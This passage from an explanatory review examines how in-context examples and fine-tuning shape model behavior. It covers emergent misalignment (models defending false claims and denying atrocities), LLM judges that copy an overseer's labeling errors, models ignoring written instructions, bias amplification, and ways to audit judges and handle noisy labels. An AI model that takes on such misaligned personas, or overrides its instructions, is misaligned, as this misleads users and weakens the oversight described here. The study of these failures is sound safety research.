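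Sturgeon and colleagues looked for a difference inside the models. They used linear probes that separate true statements from false ones, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They had models play historical figures, then measured false statements that those figures would have believed. Prompts, biographical facts in the context and ordinary persona fine-tuning all changed what the models wrote but had little effect on how they represented truth. These are the results for two kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B:

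| | Persona fine-tuning | Emergent-misalignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the truth score of relevant false statements | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| False claims defended when challenged | 14% | 56% |

For emergent misalignment, the relevant statements denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible. The comparison suggests that what a model is trained on matters as much as whether its weights change, since persona fine-tuning changed the weights too. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may measure something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. They also didn't test emergent misalignment caused by a prompt, so we can't conclude that prompt-induced misalignment is always shallower than the trained kind.

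By contrast, Berczi, Kim and colleagues found in *Personascope* that a two-sentence instruction gave GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning did. The two studies may disagree partly because they measure depth differently.

### Whether honest mistakes spread

Most of these experiments used examples that no honest, competent demonstrator would produce. The common misconceptions come closest, because people sincerely believe them, but few people would give 16 false answers in a row. Afonin and colleagues therefore also mixed misconceptions with true answers. This table gives the share of misaligned answers for each mixture:

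| Misaligned answers (%) | 25% of examples false | 50% false | 75% false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 1.6 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| Grok 4 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

The effect nearly disappears when a quarter of the examples are false, which is close to the reviewer's four wrong labels out of twenty. Each model answered 48 questions ten times, so the effect amounts to about two to eight answers out of 480. For two of the four models, the confidence interval includes zero.

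The model may be inferring what kind of author wrote the examples, which would explain this pattern. In an invented example, 98 percent of authors are careful and give false answers 2 percent of the time, 1.9 percent are careless and do so 30 percent of the time, and 0.1 percent mislead on purpose and do so 90 percent of the time. After 4 false answers in 16, Bayes' rule gives a 95 percent chance that the author is careless and almost no chance that the author is misleading on purpose. After 16 false answers in 16, the author is almost certainly misleading on purpose. But a model that only continues patterns would also respond most strongly when every example is false, so the table doesn't settle which explanation is right.

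The effect also depends on the kind of falsehood. Gemini 3 Pro gave misaligned answers 32.6 percent of the time after examples of conspiracy theories, but only 3.1 percent after examples of simple logical errors. Logical errors had no effect on Grok 4 or Kimi K2 Thinking. Some of the answers counted as misaligned were just more misconceptions, such as the claim that only more alcohol cures a hangover. A model can therefore extend false beliefs to a new subject without becoming hostile.

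None of these experiments shows that a competent demonstrator's occasional mistakes make a model behave worse on unrelated requests. The earlier studies that trained models on wrong solutions measured performance only on tasks such as mathematics and programming. A direct test would put the reviewer's twenty labels in a prompt, once with the four mistakes and once with them corrected, and then ask the model for unrelated advice. Fine-tuning two models on many such labels, one with the mistakes and one without, and asking them for the same advice would show whether training affects unrelated behavior more than prompting does.

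## Using examples to instruct and oversee a model

Suppose the software company now has one model answer its customers and a second model, the judge, check each answer before it goes out. The judge reads the question and the proposed answer and returns "accept" or "reject". The support manager instructs the judge by labeling a dozen past answers, and the judge then applies what it learned from them to thousands of answers that no person reads.

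Researchers also use examples to direct content moderation. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes prompts that combine the text of a policy with examples of posts that do and don't violate it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), the prompts include ten labeled posts for each of nine kinds of violation, plus safe posts. This was too much for the open-weight models to handle in one call, so the researchers split each decision into three.

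### From the manager's labels to the judge's verdicts

Suppose the manager's twelve examples contain slips, a consistent error and a gap in coverage. The manager clicked "accept" on two bad answers by accident. The manager also believes that cancellations take effect immediately, when under the contract they take effect at the end of the month, and so accepts every answer that promises an immediate cancellation. None of the examples covers an answer that asks a customer for a password.

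The judge will probably correct the accidental clicks if it can already tell good answers from bad ones. If it has to learn the standard from the examples alone, even one wrong label may mislead it, as in the tests by Jiao and colleagues.

The judge is less likely to correct the error about cancellations, because the manager's labels on this point all agree and general knowledge doesn't include the company's contract. If the manager had accepted answers telling customers to email their passwords, the judge's prior might have overridden a few such labels. A judge's prior can therefore protect against errors that conflict with common knowledge, but not against errors about the company's own rules.

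An overseer can make a consistent error without being able to state it. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, found that models learn from examples to associate a text's length with its label. A manager who tends to accept longer answers could pass on that preference without noticing it.

The manager's error also adds "accept" labels to the prompt, which can affect verdicts on unrelated answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B judge whether a model's answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. They kept 200 answers fixed and changed the mix of verdicts in the judge's four examples. Two people labeled the same 200 answers, another model settled their disagreements, and 56.5 percent of the answers were accepted.

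| Examples labeled "accept" | Answers the judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With three "accept" examples, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 answers that the human standard rejected. On a second set of videos, it accepted 83 percent of answers, while the human standard accepted 63.5 percent. Three "reject" examples had no comparable effect in the other direction.

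Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers and that the extra "accept" examples strengthened this tendency. Their data don't fit this well, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the human standard in three of four comparisons. The main result also comes from one set of four examples, which differed from the others in its mix of question types. In a separate test with one example per prompt, "accept" examples again raised acceptance rates, by 5 and 7 points on the two sets of videos.

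A judge can match the human acceptance rate and still be unreliable. With the first balanced set, the judge disagreed with the human standard on 82 of 200 answers, but it wrongly accepted about as many answers as it wrongly rejected.

If this pattern holds for other judges, the manager's error could make the judge more lenient about everything. Balancing "accept" and "reject" examples would reduce that risk even if nobody had found the error, but the judge could still approve false promises about cancellations.

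When the examples don't cover a kind of answer, the judge has to rely on its prior or on a rule inferred from the other examples. It might well reject a request for a password without having seen an example of one. Adding more examples doesn't reliably fill such gaps. In *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025), adding randomly chosen examples often lowered performance, while choosing examples similar to the text being judged improved it. But Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task resembled a stored run, agents copied the run more closely, including its mistakes.

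### A mistake can look like an unusual rule

Suppose someone else reads the manager's labels without knowing the contract. The company may really cancel accounts immediately, or the manager may be mistaken. Let $D$ be the labels. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{intended} \mid D)}{P(\text{mistaken} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{intended})}{P(\text{mistaken})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{intended})}{P(D \mid \text{mistaken})}$$

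If the manager makes the error every time, both explanations predict the same labels, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many answers the manager labels. The judge can learn from more labels to predict the manager's next verdict, but it can't learn from them whether the company wants that verdict.

No fixed policy solves this problem. Suppose 30 of every 100 odd labeling patterns are deliberate house rules and 70 are mistakes. A judge that always follows the labels adopts all 70 mistakes, while one that always overrides them breaks all 30 house rules. Always overriding would be safer here, but it would make the judge almost useless to a company with many unusual rules. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) cites a case of such overriding, in which models chose the correct option in multiple-choice questions even when told to do otherwise.

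Even correct examples can fit more than one rule. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave two GPT-3 models 16 examples that fit two rules equally well. In one task, every positive review was about a film and was labeled 1, and every negative review was about a restaurant and was labeled 0, so the labels could follow either sentiment or topic. When tested on these reviews in combinations where the rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews, both models strongly favored sentiment.

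They then tried to steer the models toward the less standard rule in each task. This table gives the share of answers that followed that rule, averaged over many tasks. A model with no preference would score 50 percent.

| Answers following the less standard rule (%) | GPT-3 davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous examples only | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5 | 54.9 |
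| Written instruction | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Short explanation with each example | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Half the examples fit only the intended rule | 65.5 | 51.6 |

In the last row, eight of the 16 examples contradicted the more standard rule, yet text-davinci-002 followed the intended rule only about half the time. Explanations worked better for this model. Written instructions also helped it, but they didn't help the original GPT-3, which had no instruction training.

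Some rules were much harder to teach than others. In a task about whether one sentence implies another, naming the sources in the labels raised text-davinci-002's use of the text's source (government documents or fiction) from 29 to 96 percent. But when the intended rule was about sentence length, a written instruction raised the model's use of that rule only from 27 to 34 percent. This may be compatible with Schoch and Ji's result, because length might influence a model's verdicts without replacing its main rule.

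### When the written rule and the examples disagree

The company could write "Cancellations take effect at the end of the month" above the manager's examples. The judge would have a correct rule and several examples that contradict it. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) cites evidence that models of that period relied heavily on examples and even ignored detailed task definitions when examples were available.

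Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested this conflict in 13 newer models. The user first gave an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". The conversation then included 1 to 50 replies, presented as the model's own, that broke the instruction, for example by answering "EU". The researchers measured how often the model's next reply followed the instruction. Some instructions called for a fixed phrase, and others for a full response, such as a translation into Russian.

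| Replies following the instruction (%) | Fixed phrases | Full responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |
| Average of 13 models | 27 | 43 |

After three contrary replies, only six of the 13 models still followed fixed-phrase instructions more than half the time. The models' performance was not clearly related to their scores on a test of difficult science questions.

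A judge that returns only "accept" or "reject" may be especially easy to sway. In a follow-up with three models, sorting questions into "science" and "humanities" gave results like those for fixed phrases, even though sorting required reading each question. Writing a few sentences of varied text made the models more robust, even when the text had nothing to do with the question. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied output matters more than engaging with the content.

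Reasoning before answering also helped. It raised GPT-5.2's rate of following instructions from 17 to 64 percent for fixed phrases and from 57 to 92 percent for full responses. For Hermes-4 70B, the rates rose from 2 to 68 percent and from 4 to 60. But Hermes sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one.

These results probably overstate the danger to the company's judge, because every reply in the history broke the instruction, while most of the manager's labels agree with the company's rules. The experiment also treats the instruction as correct. If the company's written rule were outdated and the manager's examples were right, a judge that followed the examples would do better.

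Some models followed fixed-phrase instructions less often when the instructions conflicted with their training. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87 percent of those that agreed with its training, such as to say that the earth is round, but only 6 percent of those that conflicted with it, such as to say that the earth is flat. Most of the 13 models showed little or no such difference. For some models, then, a written rule may give the least protection when it is unusual. The difference may be smaller for a house rule about cancellations, which conflicts with a model's training much less than a false statement about the earth does.

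Even one example can create the conflict. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) gives a word a new meaning and then adds one sentence that uses it. It reports that a model's behavior depends on how that sentence relates to the stated definition.

Ideally, the judge would tell the manager about the conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models are good at detecting conflicts between written requirements when asked to look for them. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an F1 score of 91.5 percent. But when models had to carry out conflicting requirements, they rarely mentioned the conflict or asked for clarification. If the same is true of conflicts between rules and examples, the company should ask the judge to list any examples that break the written rule.

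### Correct examples that do harm

Correct labels can also lead a judge astray. Qiu and colleagues call this the correctness–utility gap. An example is correct if its label is right for its input. Its utility depends on the rest of the prompt and on the cases the model will face. If $R(D)$ is the model's expected error rate with the examples $D$, the utility of example $i$ is

$$U_i = R(D \setminus i) - R(D)$$

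where $D \setminus i$ is the same prompt without that example. A correct example with negative utility makes the model less accurate.

One test used 32 labeled film reviews as examples in the prompt. Some were edited to reverse their sentiment, and their labels were updated to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say...", and its label changed from positive to negative. When all 32 examples were edited this way, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4 to 56.9 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 98.2 to 66.0 percent.

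Replacing the examples with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" did little harm, so the loss of ordinary reviews doesn't explain the drop. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the reversal of sentiment as part of the rule. If a model relies mostly on words like "wonderful", a correctly labeled negation is much like a flipped label.

The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models were almost unaffected. Smaller models also lost accuracy in a test of logical reasoning, where the researchers added distracting facts to the examples and shuffled the premises without changing the correct answers. On the hardest problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.8 percent with clean examples, 51.9 percent with altered examples, and 53.0 percent with no examples.

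A conscientious overseer can easily create this problem by labeling only tricky cases, assuming that the judge can handle easy ones. A small judge may then start to treat ordinary answers as tricky. Testing the judge on ordinary answers will reveal the problem, which checking the labels would miss.

Correct examples can also make a model treat groups of people differently. In *The Silent Amplifier*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models classify sentences as expressing joy, anger, sadness or fear. Each sentence referred to a person by a name or pronoun associated with a gender or race. In one case, examples made OPT-6.7B much better at recognizing sadness in sentences about women and worse at recognizing it in sentences about men.

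| Sad sentences classified correctly | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 52% | 68% |
| With examples | 88% | 42% |

The model labeled 54 percent of the sad sentences about men as fear, compared with 8 percent of those about women. This is an extreme case. Across random selections of examples, the model's largest gender gap for any emotion averaged 18 points and reached 47 at worst. When Guo and colleagues claim that examples amplify bias, they mainly mean that such worst cases are more biased than the worst cases without examples. Most of the models they used are several years old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

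Overall accuracy can hide differences in accuracy between groups. With randomly selected examples, GPT-J was 84 percent accurate, and its accuracy for men and women differed by 4 percentage points on average. With examples selected by how predictable their text was to the model, it was 83 percent accurate, but the difference was 9 points.

Guo and colleagues reduced the bias by training a short sequence of numbers placed before the prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. For OPT-6.7B with random examples, this lowered the largest gender gap for any emotion from 47 to 32 points, while accuracy fell from 81 to 78 percent. Using equal numbers of examples about men and women lowered the gap to 33 points, with 80 percent accuracy, but didn't reduce the largest difference in overall accuracy. Both methods require a record of the gender in each training sentence, but training the sequence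 also requires access to the model's internals.

### Auditing a judge for its overseer's mistakes

The company can measure how much of the manager's error the judge has picked up. In this invented audit, the legal department supplies the correct verdicts. It selects 30 answers that promise an immediate cancellation, which the manager would wrongly accept, and 30 bad answers on other subjects, which the manager would correctly reject. The judge evaluates all 60 twice, once with the manager's examples in its prompt and once with the same examples but corrected labels.

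| Answers the judge wrongly accepts | After correct examples | After the manager's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 answers the manager gets wrong | 4 | 21 |
| 30 answers the manager gets right | 3 | 5 |

Error transmission is $(21-4)/30 = 17/30$, or 57 percentage points. In the second row, the increase is only 2 in 30, or 7 points, so the judge has mostly copied the manager's specific error and hasn't become much more lenient in general. With 30 answers, the margin of error on the 57 points is about 20 points.

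The company should repeat the audit with several sets of examples. In Ahmad and colleagues' tests with one example in the prompt, changing the example moved the score on the first set of videos by up to 18 points, partly because the answers being judged also changed. Verdicts can also vary from run to run. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) measures this variation by having a judge apply the same instructions twice, which gives a baseline to compare against when the instructions change.

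An audit like this requires trusted answers both to correct the examples for the baseline and to decide which test verdicts are wrong. They are easy to get here because the contract settles the question. Neither the manager nor a colleague the manager trained could supply them. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) uses simulated labels to illustrate the problem. The labeling instructions omit the part of the definition that excludes violent events, so both the human labelers and the model count violent events as protests. Comparing the model's labels with the human ones wouldn't reveal the omission.

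Trusted answers are harder to get when the overseer is less expert than the model. Suppose the judge reviews computer programs for security flaws and rejects one that the overseer had approved. The overseer can't tell whether the reported flaw is real. If the audit treats the overseer's verdicts as correct, it counts every correction as an error, and a judge that copies every verdict, including the mistakes, gets a perfect score. Burns and colleagues could measure how far strong models improved on weak labels only because the researchers also had the correct labels.

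Some tasks can be checked without relying on the overseer's judgment. A company can run a program against tests or wait to see whether a prediction comes true. It can also plant flaws in programs and count how many the judge catches. But someone has to understand a flaw to plant it, so this can't show how the judge handles flaws that nobody at the company recognizes.

A small set of trusted answers can also correct a judge's overall acceptance rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates how often a judge accepts good answers and how often it accepts bad ones, then takes both rates into account in a statistical test. If the judge accepts a share $t$ of good answers, a share $f$ of bad ones and a share $a$ of all answers, the true share of good answers is

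$$q = \frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

For Ahmad and colleagues' judge with three "accept" examples, $a$ is 86.0 percent, $t$ is 93.8 percent and $f$ is 75.9 percent, so the correction recovers the human rate of 56.5 percent. But if the estimate of $f$ were 2 points too high, the result would fall to about 51 percent. The correction is this sensitive to small errors because the judge accepts good and bad answers at such similar rates. The correction also can't identify which answers the judge got wrong.

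### What each remedy requires

*In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways to handle wrong labels in a prompt. Four use a separate classifier trained on correct labels. Correction replaces every label with the classifier's prediction. Weighting adds "high" or "low" to each label to show the classifier's confidence in it. Reordering puts doubtful examples first, because models tend to give more weight to later ones. Selection removes the most doubtful examples.

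The fifth method, rectification, uses a fine-tuned GPT-2 model that reads all ten examples together and writes a corrected list of labels. This table shows how accurately GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Share of wrong labels | Untreated | Weighting | Reordering | Rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.4 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 78.4 |
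| 10% | 76.0 | 77.2 | 68.1 | 77.7 |
| 20% | 75.5 | 74.8 | 62.0 | 77.2 |
| 30% | 67.9 | 70.8 | 49.0 | 77.2 |
| 40% | 47.8 | 53.4 | 35.0 | 75.5 |
| 50% | 51.5 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 76.2 |

Without treatment, accuracy fell by about 3 points when 20 percent of the labels were wrong, and by more than 30 when 40 percent were wrong. Rectification prevented almost all of this loss. Reordering made accuracy worse because the classifier often misjudged which examples were doubtful, and selection failed on this task for the same reason. Correction gave the same accuracy at every error rate because it discards all the original labels.

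All five methods need trusted labels, here for a tenth of the training data, or about 367 sentence pairs. A manager with twelve examples doesn't have that many. A company with enough trusted labels could simply use those pairs as the examples, but Kang and colleagues don't compare this option with rectification.

The wrong labels in these tests were also random. If the manager supplied the "trusted" labels, the rectifier would learn that immediate cancellations are correct and might even change correct labels to match. Rectification can also damage good labels. On a task with five possible labels, it reduced the share of correct labels from 90 percent to 67 percent. Removing errors from the context or marking them as mistakes helped in some of the earlier experiments, but this also requires someone who can identify the errors.

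A written rule requires much less data than examples, though its author has to know the rule. The manager would write that cancellations take effect immediately, but a lawyer could spot the mistake in that one sentence more easily than in a dozen labeled answers. The written rule also makes clear that the manager means to accept these answers, whereas the labels alone could have other explanations. The company can then decide whether it agrees.

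Clearer instructions don't guarantee better verdicts, however. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were more consistent when they wrote down their criteria before comparing answers. But in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model with no access to human labels clarified the grading instructions for a panel of five judges, and the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with humans. In the company's case, a clearer version of the manager's mistaken rule could lead every judge to make the same mistake.

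Several labelers can outvote one person's mistake but not a mistake that most of them share, and they are more likely to share mistakes when they work from the same instructions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) had a Llama model and a Gemma model classify reports of political violence using the same instructions. Of 50 reports that belonged in the category "other", Llama labeled 15 as assassinations and Gemma labeled nine, and all nine were among Llama's 15. If the two models had picked those reports at random, about three would have overlapped. The instructions may have caused the shared errors, but some reports may also have been harder to classify.

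Even judges with different tendencies don't always correct one another's errors. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, three judges graded 200 answers about medical images. Their grades deviated from the human grader's in different directions, but their majority vote wasn't clearly better than the single judge the researchers had been using.

Disagreement between models can still help a company decide which cases an expert should check. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to direct experts' effort when trusted labels are scarce. In the political violence example, the expert would see the six reports that only Llama called assassinations, but not the nine that both models got wrong. To find those, the company would also have to send the expert a random sample of cases where the models agree.
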